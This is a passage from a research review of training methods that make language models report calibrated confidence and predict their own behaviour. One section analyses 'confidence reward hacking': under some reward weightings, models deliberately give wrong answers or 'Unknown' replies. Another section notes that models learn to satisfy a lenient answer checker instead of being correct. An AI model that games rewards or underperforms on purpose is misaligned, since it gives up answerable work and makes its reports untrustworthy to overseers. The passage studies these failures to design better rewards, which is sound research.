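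Rewarding Doubt doesn't reward the answer itself, so the model gains nothing by getting it wrong on purpose. The answers can still drift if the trained adapter is active when the model answers, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues go too far in saying that leaving the answer unrewarded ensures that training doesn't affect correctness. Their method handles such drift better than training on stored labels does, because it grades each new answer.

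It isn't clear whether training the answer and confidence together works better. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR and with Rewarding Doubt. RLCR had a lower ECE on mathematics (0.14 against 0.17), but Rewarding Doubt did better on general reasoning and factual questions (0.24 against 0.31).

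The same approach can produce several confidences in one response. LoVeC, a method for longer texts, has the model attach a confidence to each sentence and rewards the model with a logarithmic score based on whether a judge finds the sentence factual. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers at once. For example, a model given a patient's symptoms might report tuberculosis at 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each. On a set of medical cases, the trained model found more of the plausible diagnoses than ordinary RLCR did with three separate attempts, but its first answer was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

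### When a wrong answer pays

A reward for correct answers doesn't always prevent deliberate mistakes, because the calibration term can outweigh it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls such mistakes "confidence reward hacking" and works out when a reward encourages them.

Suppose a developer doubles the calibration term, so that the reward is z − 2(c − z)². An honest model now expects

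p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

If the calibration term has weight k, a model that tries to answer correctly and reports its confidence honestly has a negative expected reward whenever its chance of being right, p, is below 1 − 1/k. It would do better to give a wrong answer with no confidence, for a reward of 0. When k = 2, this happens whenever p is below one half, and at p = 30% the expected reward for an honest attempt is −0.12. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight at which a deliberately wrong answer never has the higher expected reward.

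Tan and colleagues extend this to any pair of smooth functions f and g, where f(c) is the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require that higher confidence never lowers f or raises g, that honesty gives the highest expected reward, and that an honest model never expects less because its chance of success has risen. A reward meets all three requirements exactly when

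f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1

and f is at least as large as g when c is close to 0. Here f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two functions. The equality makes honesty optimal, because it sets the slope of the expected reward to zero at c = p. The final condition makes a right answer worth at least as much as a wrong one even when the model has almost no confidence in it. For RLCR, both ratios are −2, and f and g are both 0 at c = 0. Doubling the calibration term makes f(0) = −1 while g(0) stays at 0, so the final condition fails.

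Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to exams that penalise guessing. A right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Suppose the model takes this exam at every threshold t and answers whenever its stated confidence, c, is above t. If we average the scores, weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², which is the RLCR reward. Overstating confidence makes the model answer in exams where it should have left a blank, and understating it does the reverse.

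Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards to see whether models respond to these incentives. The table shows the model's accuracy on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| z (correctness only) | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| z − (c − z)² (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| z − 2(c − z)² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
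| z plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| −(c − z)² (calibration only) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the calibration term was doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up where it was least likely to succeed. The logarithmic score reduced accuracy more, as the theory predicts, because it makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Late in training, models sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that to a confident mistake, but the model was also giving up on questions it could have answered. RLCR would have let it attempt them and state a low confidence.

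Training with a bad incentive doesn't always produce bad behaviour. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the doubled calibration term reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, another maths set, it made hardly any difference, even on hard problems that the model solved only about 32% of the time. Damani and colleagues also found no collapse when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. But in a toy task where the model guessed the next draw from five options, the same score led it to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. Tan and colleagues don't establish when models learn to exploit such incentives.

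A safe reward also doesn't guarantee good training. One of the rewards that met every condition left the model with 33% accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for the correctness reward. The conditions describe which policy gets the highest reward, but they don't ensure that training reaches that policy.

Safe rewards can penalise overconfidence and underconfidence equally or penalise one more than the other. RLCR penalises a confidence that is 0.2 too high as much as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues built other safe rewards that penalise one of these errors more, and the trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the intended direction. A developer who worries more about illusions than omissions could therefore choose a reward that favours underconfidence.

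### Confidence values the model never tries

On-policy training can reward only what the model outputs. If a model almost never outputs "30%", it has few chances to learn when 30% is right. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of confidences before reinforcement learning the *confidence prior*. In the three models they examined, the prior was concentrated on a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

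Their analysis treats each confidence value as an option that the model selects with probability π_i. A raw score, or logit, determines this probability. If u_i is the expected reward for stating value i and J is the average reward over all values, the gradient that changes the logit is

π_i × (u_i − J)

If π_i is small, training raises the probability of even a much better value only slowly. Suppose a model can say only 0.9 or 0.3 about an answer with a 30% chance of being right. Saying 0.3 scores 0.36 more on average than saying 0.9. If the model says each half the time, the gradient towards 0.3 is 0.09. If it says 0.3 only 1% of the time, the gradient is about 0.0036, or 25 times weaker. When training uses sampled responses, a rare value may not appear at all. A value that the model states once in a thousand responses has about a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 32.

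When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not improve. The model moved between a few confidence values it used often, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. The finished model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. But its AUROC across eight mathematics tests was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, so a narrow range of confidences doesn't rule out useful reports.

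Their remedy, CalibSFT, prepares the model with supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question from the original model and give each answer the target

c\* = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × z

where q is the share of the 50 answers that were right. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its right answers receive a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2, which average 0.4. Wang and colleagues then choose equal numbers of examples for each target, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't practise its own mistakes.

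Starting RLCR from this model reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks, and slightly raised accuracy. ECE and AUROC also improved with each of the four other confidence rewards tested. CalibSFT alone was less reliable. On tasks outside mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

CalibSFT uses stored labels measured on the original model, so they can become outdated as training changes it. This matters less here because the labels only need to get the model to use the full range of confidences. Reinforcement learning then corrects the confidence values against fresh answers.

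### What remains of the delay

Even in on-policy training, the responses can lag slightly behind the model. GRPO, the algorithm behind RLCR, samples a group of responses from one version of the weights and updates the model on them. If it makes several updates from the same group, the later updates use slightly old responses. GRPO compensates by comparing how likely each piece of text is under the new and old weights. If the new weights make a piece 20% more likely, it counts 1.2 times as much, up to a limit. The delay shrinks from a whole training run to a few updates, and the marks on the old answers remain correct.

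A larger restriction is that someone has to be able to check the answers. Rewarding Doubt accepts a trivia answer if its words overlap enough with the correct one. By that measure, "not Paris" would count as right when the answer is "Paris". The model then learns to predict what the checker will accept, which may differ from what is true. To reduce such errors, Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers. If a question has no known answer, the model's answer can't be marked.

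Reports are also scored against fresh answers only while training with this reward continues. If a developer trains a model with RLCR and then teaches it new facts in the usual way, nothing in the second stage checks whether its confidence still fits its answers. The frozen adapter of Fu and colleagues shows how reports can deteriorate after such updates. Further training that rewards only correctness can also worsen calibration, because a right answer gets the same reward whatever confidence the model would state. Such training raised ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.40 to 0.46 in Damani and colleagues' experiments and from 0.47 to 0.52 in Wang and colleagues'. Both groups started from models without calibration training, so the effect on an RLCR model could be smaller or larger. If later training uses questions with checkable answers, the developer can keep using the confidence reward.

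### Beyond confidence

In principle, the same method works for any self-report that someone can check by running the model. For refusals, a developer could score each prediction against the model's response to the same request in a fresh context. But the RLCR reward wouldn't work unchanged. Its first term rewards correct answers, so if z stood for refusing, that term would reward the model for refusing more. Without that term, the reward would still encourage the model to become predictable. A developer who only wants the model to describe its behavior should therefore train only the report, as in Rewarding Doubt, although this doesn't remove the fixed-point problem.

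Zeng and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a wide range of self-reports. Their benchmark has nine kinds of question, such as whether editing a prompt would change the model's answer, which part of a prompt matters most, and how often a certain feature would appear in its output. Even strong models make simple mistakes on these questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted that adding a misleading sentence to a mathematics problem would not change its answer, but the sentence changed it from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a certain task would use particular built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

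The training questions came from about 100 public datasets. A second model proposed edits, which were tested on the model being trained. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks improved the average score of all three models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but unevenly. Training models to predict how an edit early in a long conversation would affect a judge's score of the model's later behaviour improved the Llama and GPT-OSS models on the main benchmark but made the Qwen model worse.

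For most of these tasks, however, Zeng and colleagues computed the reward by comparing each new report with an old label measured on the original model. The exception was a task in which the model had to write an edit that would change its own answer. They couldn't measure an edit's effect before the model wrote it, so they tested each edit during training. Doing the same for the other tasks would mean running the model several times on the original and edited prompts for every reward.

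Training on the model's own fresh outputs may not always be best. Self-report fine-tuning teaches a model to admit that an answer it has given is wrong. In one comparison, models trained on their own errors generalised less well than models trained to admit wrong answers they would not have given. This is surprising because examples built from a model's own errors describe that model more truthfully.

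One possible explanation is that a model often can't recognise its own errors. If it believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, training it to call that answer wrong may teach it to disown answers without knowing why. But if a model knows the answer is Canberra and the developer inserts "Melbourne" into the conversation, the model can learn to report what it already knows. The comparison appeared as a forum post, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on confidence rewards. It also tested whether models admit errors, not what probabilities they state. Inserted errors still have a practical advantage, because the label "this answer is wrong" describes the answer and stays true however much the model changes.

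## Can a model trained on old labels report its current behaviour?

Relabelling and confidence rewards both keep reports accurate by running the model repeatedly during training. A developer could avoid much of that computation if old labels taught a model how to work out its own behaviour, because its reports would then change whenever its behaviour did. Experiments on simple behaviours suggest that this sometimes happens.

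Binder and colleagues reported an early result of this kind in 2024. They took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict properties of its own outputs, and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts for these answers were ordinary requests, such as naming the next country in a list, and none asked the model about itself. They then asked the model to predict properties of its responses, such as the second letter, on new prompts where its behaviour had changed. The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

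No label had described the new behaviour, and the model could not have learned from Claude's answers exactly how its responses to other prompts would change. Fine-tuning can also make a model's outputs less varied and so easier to guess. To check for this, Binder and colleagues resampled the test prompts so that the most common answer was equally common before and after the change. The predictions still matched the new behaviour better than the old.

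The effect was modest, though. At least 43% of the predictions matched neither the new behaviour nor the old. Results were similar for GPT-4 but weak for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on more than 1,000 answers made the models lose their ability to predict their own behaviour. Early tests suggested that mixing some self-prediction examples into the fine-tuning would preserve more of this ability, but Binder and colleagues left those examples out to keep the experiment simple.

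### Labels from pairs of answers

Guo and colleagues kept the self-report examples in the training throughout, and tested much more thoroughly whether the reports matched the model's behaviour as it changed. They built counterfactual labels from the pairs of runs described earlier. Each label describes what the model would do if its input were different. If Qwen3-8B answers A to a question with the line "Hint: A" but B without it, the label is that the response would change to B. If it answers B both times, the label is that the response would not change. During training, the model sees the question with the hint and has to produce the label without first answering the question without the hint.

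They trained a separate model for each of three tasks. The first used the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam with added hints. The second used 24,966 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Its labels recorded whether a system prompt that framed the story changed the model's verdict. The third used about 23,400 harmless and harmful requests, with the labels about refusals and user roles described earlier.

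Training minimises the following quantity, where θ₀ again stands for the original weights and θ for the changing ones:

average of −log p_θ(label | question about the model) + λ × average of KL( p_θ₀(answer | prompt) ‖ p_θ(answer | prompt) )

The first term falls as the model gives the correct label a higher probability. The second term, *behavioural regularisation*, is a penalty that keeps the model's ordinary answers close to those of an earlier version. It grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from that version's. The penalty's weight, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

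Both terms refer to the original model, so if the behaviour shifts anyway, the training does not directly teach the model to report the shift.

### Where old and current labels differ

Some answers shifted despite the penalty, so Guo and colleagues measured the trained model again to get new labels. On the MMLU questions, the model's reports matched the new labels 88% of the time and the original labels 78.5% of the time, although it had trained only on the original ones.

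Most of the matches say nothing about which behaviour the model is describing. If its answers have not changed, the two labels are identical, and a model that had memorised the old label would give the same report as one that had worked out its current behaviour. The questions on which the labels differ are the only ones that separate these two explanations. An invented split of 1,000 questions shows how they produce the gap:

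| Questions | Number | Reports matching current behaviour | Reports matching original behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels the same | 840 | 750 | 750 |
| Labels differ | 160 | 126 | 34 |
| All | 1,000 | 876 (87.6%) | 784 (78.4%) |

These totals are close to the published scores. The 9-point gap comes entirely from 160 questions, on which the reports followed current behaviour 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that same rate on the MMLU task when the two labels conflicted. The rate was 82% for the Reddit verdicts and 63% for refusals.

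Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the reports matched the original labels better than the current behaviour. On the MMLU task, the unregularised model's answers moved much further from the original ones. During training, it still gave the original answers, both with and without the hint, on only about 54% of questions, compared with about 86% for the regularised model. Most of the drop came in the first 1,000 steps, and nearly all of it was in the answers given with a hint. The model was learning to describe how it used to respond to hints while its response to them was changing.

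Guo and colleagues use the term *introspective coupling* for reports that match a model's current behaviour better than the behaviour recorded in the labels. They also found it on the MMLU task with Llama 3.1 8B, with smaller and larger Qwen models, and with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The models did not have this skill before training. When the researchers gave the original Qwen3-8B a few examples in the prompt instead of training it, its reports matched its behaviour only 14% to 18% of the time.

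### Did the behaviour become easier to describe?

A model that had learned to ignore every hint could pass the comparison with current behaviour by always reporting that hints would not change its answer. A model that refuses every request could likewise pass by always reporting that it would refuse.

To check for this, Guo and colleagues sorted the MMLU behaviour into eight categories and found that each kept roughly its original share. They also calculated separate F1 scores for the "would change" and "would not change" reports. For "would change", F1 combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the model predicted. Both scores were above 88%, whereas a model that always gave the same verdict would have scored zero on one of them.

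The trained model's behaviour could still have become more regular in some way that these counts don't capture. To test this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first trained model's answers and labels. If the new behaviour were easier to describe, the copy should have learned it more easily than the first model had learned the original labels. But the copy's reports matched its training labels 78.5% of the time, the same as the first model's had. The copy also described the first model less accurately than the first model described itself. When the copy's behaviour drifted during this training, its reports again followed its own behaviour more closely than they followed the labels.

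### How accurate must the labels be?

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling depends on how accurately the labels describe the model while it is learning from them. If most labels are true of the current model, it can fit them by working out its current answers. If many are false, it may fit them better by memorising them or learning some other pattern. They tested this on the MMLU task by changing the agreement between labels and behaviour in three ways.

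First, they varied λ across five orders of magnitude. Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, 1/200 of the value in the main experiments, and the gap stayed about the same at higher values. The model's answers also began to stay much closer to the original ones around there. A developer would therefore not need a strong penalty, although the threshold could differ for another model or task.

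This experiment leaves open whether the model has to stay close to its original behaviour or only to whatever the labels describe. To test this, Guo and colleagues generated new labels from the current model at every training step, keeping each true label with probability ν and otherwise replacing it with a randomly chosen alternative. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were true. At 60% or below, the reports became much less accurate about both the current and the original behaviour. The model's answers matched the original ones only about half the time at every noise level, so the difference here came from the accuracy of the labels, not closeness to the original model.

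The collapse at 60% is surprising because true labels still outnumbered the false ones. A model that learned the most common label for each kind of case would have reported correctly, so the failure must lie in how the model learned from the labels.

A developer should not treat 70% agreement as a general threshold, because other training runs could need more or less. Guo and colleagues ran this test at five times their usual learning rate, because at the usual rate even many false labels barely reduced the accuracy of the reports. Their false labels were also random, whereas stale labels together describe an earlier version of the model, and a network might learn that description even where it could not learn random errors.

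In the third test, Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with ones measured on Llama 3.1 8B, while the penalty still kept the answers near Qwen's original ones. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of questions. Even when every label came from Llama, the trained Qwen model's reports matched its own current behaviour better than they matched Llama's behaviour or the original Qwen's. However, they matched its current behaviour only 69% of the time, instead of 88%.

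This result also helps to show whether a high match between reports and current behaviour arises because the model has started acting on its reports. Training on Llama labels did not noticeably make the model answer more like Llama. The trained model matched the original Qwen's answers on about 80% of questions and Llama's on about 55%, and these figures hardly changed as the share of Llama labels grew.

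A model can learn to describe itself from descriptions of another model, possibly because the labels mainly teach it what kind of question it has to answer. The network already computes an answer to each multiple-choice question, so training may reuse that computation more easily than it could store more than 12,000 separate facts about what Llama did. The reports would then reflect what the current weights compute, even when the labels came from elsewhere.

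### Other training at the same time

In these experiments, behaviour changed only as a side effect of the self-report training or its settings, but developers usually want to know about changes that come from other data. Guo and colleagues therefore mixed in further training examples that taught behaviour and contained no self-reports.

They began with nonsense questions, so the model could have no prior knowledge of the answers. One asked which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", with four invented words as options. After training on the answers, the model was right 90.5% of the time when it reported how its response to these questions would change without a hint, though it had never seen a self-report label for any of them. A model with the same self-report training but no training on the nonsense questions predicted these responses only at chance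 level.

On new nonsense questions, the reports were right 79.8% of the time, but this test is easier than it looks. The questions have no correct answers, and the trained model followed the hint whenever there was one. With four options, the hint matched the model's own choice about a quarter of the time, so the response changed on about three quarters of the questions. A model that had learned this pattern could often predict that its response would change. But a fully correct report also had to name the option the model would have chosen without the hint. Those choices were spread almost evenly over the four letters, so a random guess would be right only a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that the model can name an answer it has not given, but weaker evidence that it can identify when hints affect it.

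Guo and colleagues then added four kinds of more realistic data. They combined the MMLU task with real user conversations in one run and with unusually warm, empathetic replies in another, because earlier research had found that such replies make models more sycophantic. They combined the refusal task with general web text and, separately, with examples of blunt refusals. Qwen3-8B usually refuses indirectly and at length, so the blunt examples changed how it refused.

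All four kinds of data changed the model's behaviour on the original task. In each case, its reports fitted its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also fitted the new behaviour better than did the reports of a model that had the self-report training without the extra data. This second comparison matters because a model could score fairly well by describing only the behaviour that had not changed. It is also the clearest evidence that the reports followed the behaviour, since the extra data changed what the model did but contained nothing about how to describe it.

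However, the self-report training and the penalty on the original task both continued throughout these runs. The experiments therefore don't show what happens if a developer finishes the self-report training, removes the penalty and updates the model a month later. Binder and colleagues did change the behaviour after the self-report training, but their update was small, and larger ones damaged the reports. Until someone tests a later update, the safer reading is that a fixed set of old labels can keep reports current if the developer continues training on it.

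The training mostly did little harm to the model's other abilities. With the MMLU task and user conversations, scores on general tests stayed within about 3 points of the original model's. With the refusal task and web text, accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 87% to 83%, and a truthfulness score fell from 54.5% to 47.8%. Guo and colleagues did not report scores for a model trained on the web text alone, so it isn't clear how much of these drops came from learning to report.

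### Do reports and answers use the same parts of the network?

If reports follow behaviour because the model reuses the computation that produces its answers, a change to that computation should affect both the reports and the answers. Guo and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*, which copies the network's internal values at one layer and one word position from one run into another.

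They paired questions that had the same hint but on which the model behaved differently. On one, for example, removing the hint would change the answer, and on the other it would not. They ran the model on the second question, inserted values from the first, and measured how far the output moved:

effect = (patched score − second question's score) / (first question's score − second question's score)

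An effect of 0 means the inserted values did not change the output, and 1 means they made it the same as for the first question. The researchers measured the effect once on the model's answer and once on its report, inserting the values at the same layer and position both times. They could do this because the prompt for the report contains the original question word for word.

In the regularised model, the effects on answers and reports had a correlation of 0.89 across all layers and positions, so places in the network that strongly affected the answer usually strongly affected the report too. The correlation was 0.53 in the unregularised model, whose reports described its old behaviour better, and 0.20 in the original model.

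These figures fit the idea that training connected the reports to the machinery that produces the answers, but they don't prove it. The original model could barely do the reporting task, so there was little for patching to affect consistently. Two outputs can also depend on values at the same place without using them in the same way, since both depend on the same question. The correlation of 0.53 shows that substantial overlap is possible without coupling.

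The correlation of 0.89 also concerns the answer given with the hint, while the report is about what would happen without it. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with the hint-free answer, the results were less clear. Inserting values from a "would change" question into a "would not change" question shifted answers and reports together, but inserting them in the opposite direction did not. The effects were also only about half as large. Some of this may be noise, because without the hint the two prompts no longer share the words at which the values are inserted. Guo and colleagues do not have an explanation for why the two directions differ.

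Patching is only a step towards the two-way link between behaviour and self-description that Li wants. The researchers here changed internal values that come before both the answer and the report, but did not change the report itself to see whether the answer changed too.

### Results that do not fit

In a conference abstract, Guo and colleagues wrote that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behaviour during training. The full paper drops "only", and two of its experiments show why.

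The first used adapters instead of full fine-tuning. An adapter's *rank* limits how many independent directions it can change in each weight matrix. Guo and colleagues found no coupling at ranks 32, 64 and 80, and sometimes the reports fitted the original behaviour slightly better. Coupling appeared at rank 96 and grew up to rank 256, the highest they tried. The low-rank models' behaviour had also drifted, but less than with full fine-tuning, so their labels should have fitted well throughout training. If good agreement were enough to produce coupling, these models should have shown it.

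This finding matters in practice because developers often choose adapters to save computation or so that they can switch them off while the model answers. If coupling depends on the report reusing the mechanisms that produce the answers, a small adapter may not be able to make that connection. These runs don't show whether reports from an adapter that is off during answering would follow other changes.

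The second experiment varied the learning rate. There was no coupling at the lowest rate, and the gap between current and original matches grew as the rate increased. Coupling should have weakened at higher rates, because behaviour drifted further and the labels fitted the current model less well. Guo and colleagues suggest that large steps might make the network generate reports using its existing mechanisms for producing answers, but they have not tested this.

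The gap widens partly because the two labels differ on more questions. It equals the share of questions on which they differ, multiplied by how much more often the reports match the current label than the original one on those questions. In the invented example above, the labels differed on 16% of questions and the gap was about 9 points. If the model drifted until they differed on 32%, and its reports still matched current behaviour in 79% of those cases, the gap would double to about 18 points without any closer link between reports and behaviour. Reports at high learning rates were less accurate about current behaviour than those at the usual rate, but their accuracy about the original behaviour fell faster. A developer should therefore choose training settings by how well the reports match current behaviour, and use the gap only to check whether the model is repeating old labels.

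The adapter result does not have the same arithmetic explanation. Less drift makes the gap smaller, but the gap would not disappear or turn negative if the reports still favoured current behaviour whenever the labels differed.

The range of behaviour tested is also narrow. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one task, with questions that followed a template and always specified the part of the input that might matter. A user who asks "Why did you recommend this treatment?" usually doesn't know which part to ask about. We don't yet know whether a model trained on hints would report that its advice depends on, say, the patient's name.

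The method also needs behaviour that varies. Modern models refuse nearly all clearly harmful requests whatever the user's role, so almost every label for such requests is that the response would not change. A model can learn to repeat that answer without learning anything about its behaviour. In the refusal data, cases where removing the role turned a helpful response into a refusal were so rare that the trained model never predicted one. Developers may most want to know about these cases, because the role led the model to help when it would otherwise have refused.

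### Reporting an answer and reporting whether it is right

The coupling results seem to conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, who found that a model's judgments of answerability usually got worse when training changed what it knew. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of report need different information.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its behaviour by *self-simulation*, which means computing what it would output and then working out the property it was asked about. For example, if asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model might compute "Fuji" and then report "u". It would do both steps inside the network, without writing down the intermediate answer.

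Reports that work this way would stay current automatically. Let B_θ(x) be the response of the model with weights θ to input x, and let g be the operation that extracts the property, such as taking the second letter. The report is then

J_θ(x) = g( B_θ(x) )

Self-report training has to teach the model g and how to apply g to its own simulated response. Later training that changes θ also changes B_θ(x), and the report changes with it, as long as g still works. Old labels can teach g because taking the second letter of "Fuji" is the same operation whether or not the model would still say "Fuji".

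Some indirect evidence supports this account. Binder and colleagues trained their models only on the most likely response to each prompt, yet the models' predictions also reflected how likely other responses were. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On such prompts, self-prediction training reduced the average error of Llama's predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. The training labels contained no probabilities, so the information probably came from the model itself. The improvement was smaller for some of Llama's other predictions.

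Self-simulation would also explain why the models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. A network can't easily work through hundreds of words internally before it outputs the first word of its report. The same limit may explain why coupling was weaker for refusals (63%) than for multiple-choice answers (79%). Whether Qwen refuses depends on a long, often indirect free response, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single letter.

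Answerability, Y_θ(q), is 1 only if B_θ(q) is the true answer to q. That answer is a fact outside the model, so whether the model's response is correct doesn't depend on the response alone.

Suppose a model would name Bobo-Dioulasso as the capital of Burkina Faso. It can simulate its response and correctly report that its answer would begin with B. To report that the answer would be wrong, it would need to know that the capital is Ouagadougou, and if it knew that, it would probably have given that answer. If it compared its simulated answer with its own belief, it would therefore nearly always conclude that the answer was right. Binder and colleagues also note that correctness depends on a truth the model can't access directly. Correctness was one of the properties that most of their models predicted no better than a simple guess would.

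A model can still judge correctness from clues, such as how strongly it favours one answer or how obscure the question seems. But training can change how a clue relates to correctness. The heavy round of fact training did this to Qwen's answer probabilities, so even a model that reported its current confidence exactly would then have judged its answers poorly.

Other models can sometimes use the same clues just as well. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge whether their own and each other's exam answers were right. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. Binder and colleagues, however, found that models usually predicted their own simple behaviours better than other models did.

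Xiao and colleagues also found that a record of a model's past successes and failures greatly helped predict its correctness. This suggests another reason answerability judgments become outdated. A model can learn from its labels that it usually fails on, say, questions about minor rivers. That rule may predict well until someone teaches the model about minor rivers, because learning the new facts doesn't update the rule.

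The contrast is not absolute, because a model's attempt to recall a fact is an internal event that other models can't observe. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for signs of such events by training simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's own internal values, and others used another model's values for the same question. Over all questions, the two kinds usually did about equally well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier that had in fact learned to predict the other model's success would usually be right about this one too.

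Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the classifiers on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, for the same reason that Guo and colleagues looked at conflicting labels. The model's own values now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, as it would if the classifiers were detecting whether the model had retrieved a fact. So the model seems to contain a signal about factual recall that a report could follow, but the signal is small, and a classifier finding it doesn't mean that the model uses it when asked.

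Letting a model work on a problem before it judges itself gives it more information to use. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems and asked it at successive points whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution grew longer, the probability of "yes" moved closer to 0 or 1 and better predicted the model's final verdict. They compared these probabilities with the verdict, not with whether the solution was right, so the result shows that the model settled on a verdict but not that the verdict was accurate.

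To report its behaviour, a model can run a fresh copy of itself instead of simulating itself internally. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) applies this to decisions that irrelevant information might bias. It reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided without that information, so it lets them send themselves the question with the information removed. The reply is the current model's actual decision, so it can't be out of date. This method requires an extra run and doesn't show whether the decision is correct.

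Self-simulation also requires less of a model than the word "introspection" may suggest. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) distinguish between using an internal state and representing it as a state of one's own. They compare the first to an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and the second to a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values. A model that computes "Fuji" and reports "u" needs only the first. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) treats introspection as hidden reasoning about the model's own policy (its tendencies to respond in certain ways) and reports evidence for it in the network's attention. Either process would keep reports up to date if it uses the current weights.

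The explanation based on correctness is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues trained the reports during the behavioural change and restrained the behaviour with a penalty. Fu and colleagues either taught facts without training self-reports at the same time, or froze an adapter before the next update. Some of the difference could come from the training schedule rather than the kind of report. A fairer test would be to teach one model to report both what it would answer and whether that answer would be right, then update its knowledge and compare the two reports on the questions whose answers had changed.

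## Can one reporter be trained on many versions of a model?

Labels from a single version of a model leave a reporter two ways to fit them. It can work out what the model does, or it can memorise one answer per question. Labels from several versions make memorising less useful, because the same question then has several correct answers. Suppose a developer repeatedly asks three versions of a model for the capital of Burkina Faso and records how often each is right:

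| Version | Question about the model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | How often would you name the capital of Burkina Faso correctly? | 10% |
| After training on African geography | The same | 90% |
| After further training on medical texts | The same | 50% |

A reporter that uses only the question has to give the same number for all three versions. Its best choice is 50%, which is wrong by 40 points for two of them. To do better, it needs information about the version it is describing.

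In the methods below, the reporter is an adapter. The developer freezes the versions and attaches the same adapter, φ, to each of them in turn. Training then looks for the φ that makes this quantity small:

average over versions θi and questions q of loss( J_θi+φ(q), Y_θi(q) )

Only φ changes, so the training can't alter the behaviour that the labels record, and the developer has to measure each version only once. If the adapter learns to read versions in general, it should also work on the version that the next update produces, without new labels. Testing this requires versions left out of the adapter's training.

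### Versions saved during one update

Fu and colleagues apply the idea to answerability and call it knowledge-delta training. The "delta" is the change in weights that a knowledge update makes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 32 responses to each of 5,000 trivia questions from the current model. Where the answer is wrong, replace it with the right one and leave the rest of the response alone.
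2. Train a knowledge adapter on the answer words only, and save checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way.
3. Freeze the checkpoints, ask each one every question, and record whether it answers correctly.
4. Train a second adapter, attached to each checkpoint in turn, to say whether that checkpoint can answer.

Steps 1 and 2 use the gentler update described earlier, which can still weaken other abilities. In a separate comparison of update methods, this kind of update lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 79.8% to 65.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 36.8%.

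The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B did on 1,000 held-out questions at each stage, including a final stage of reinforcement learning.

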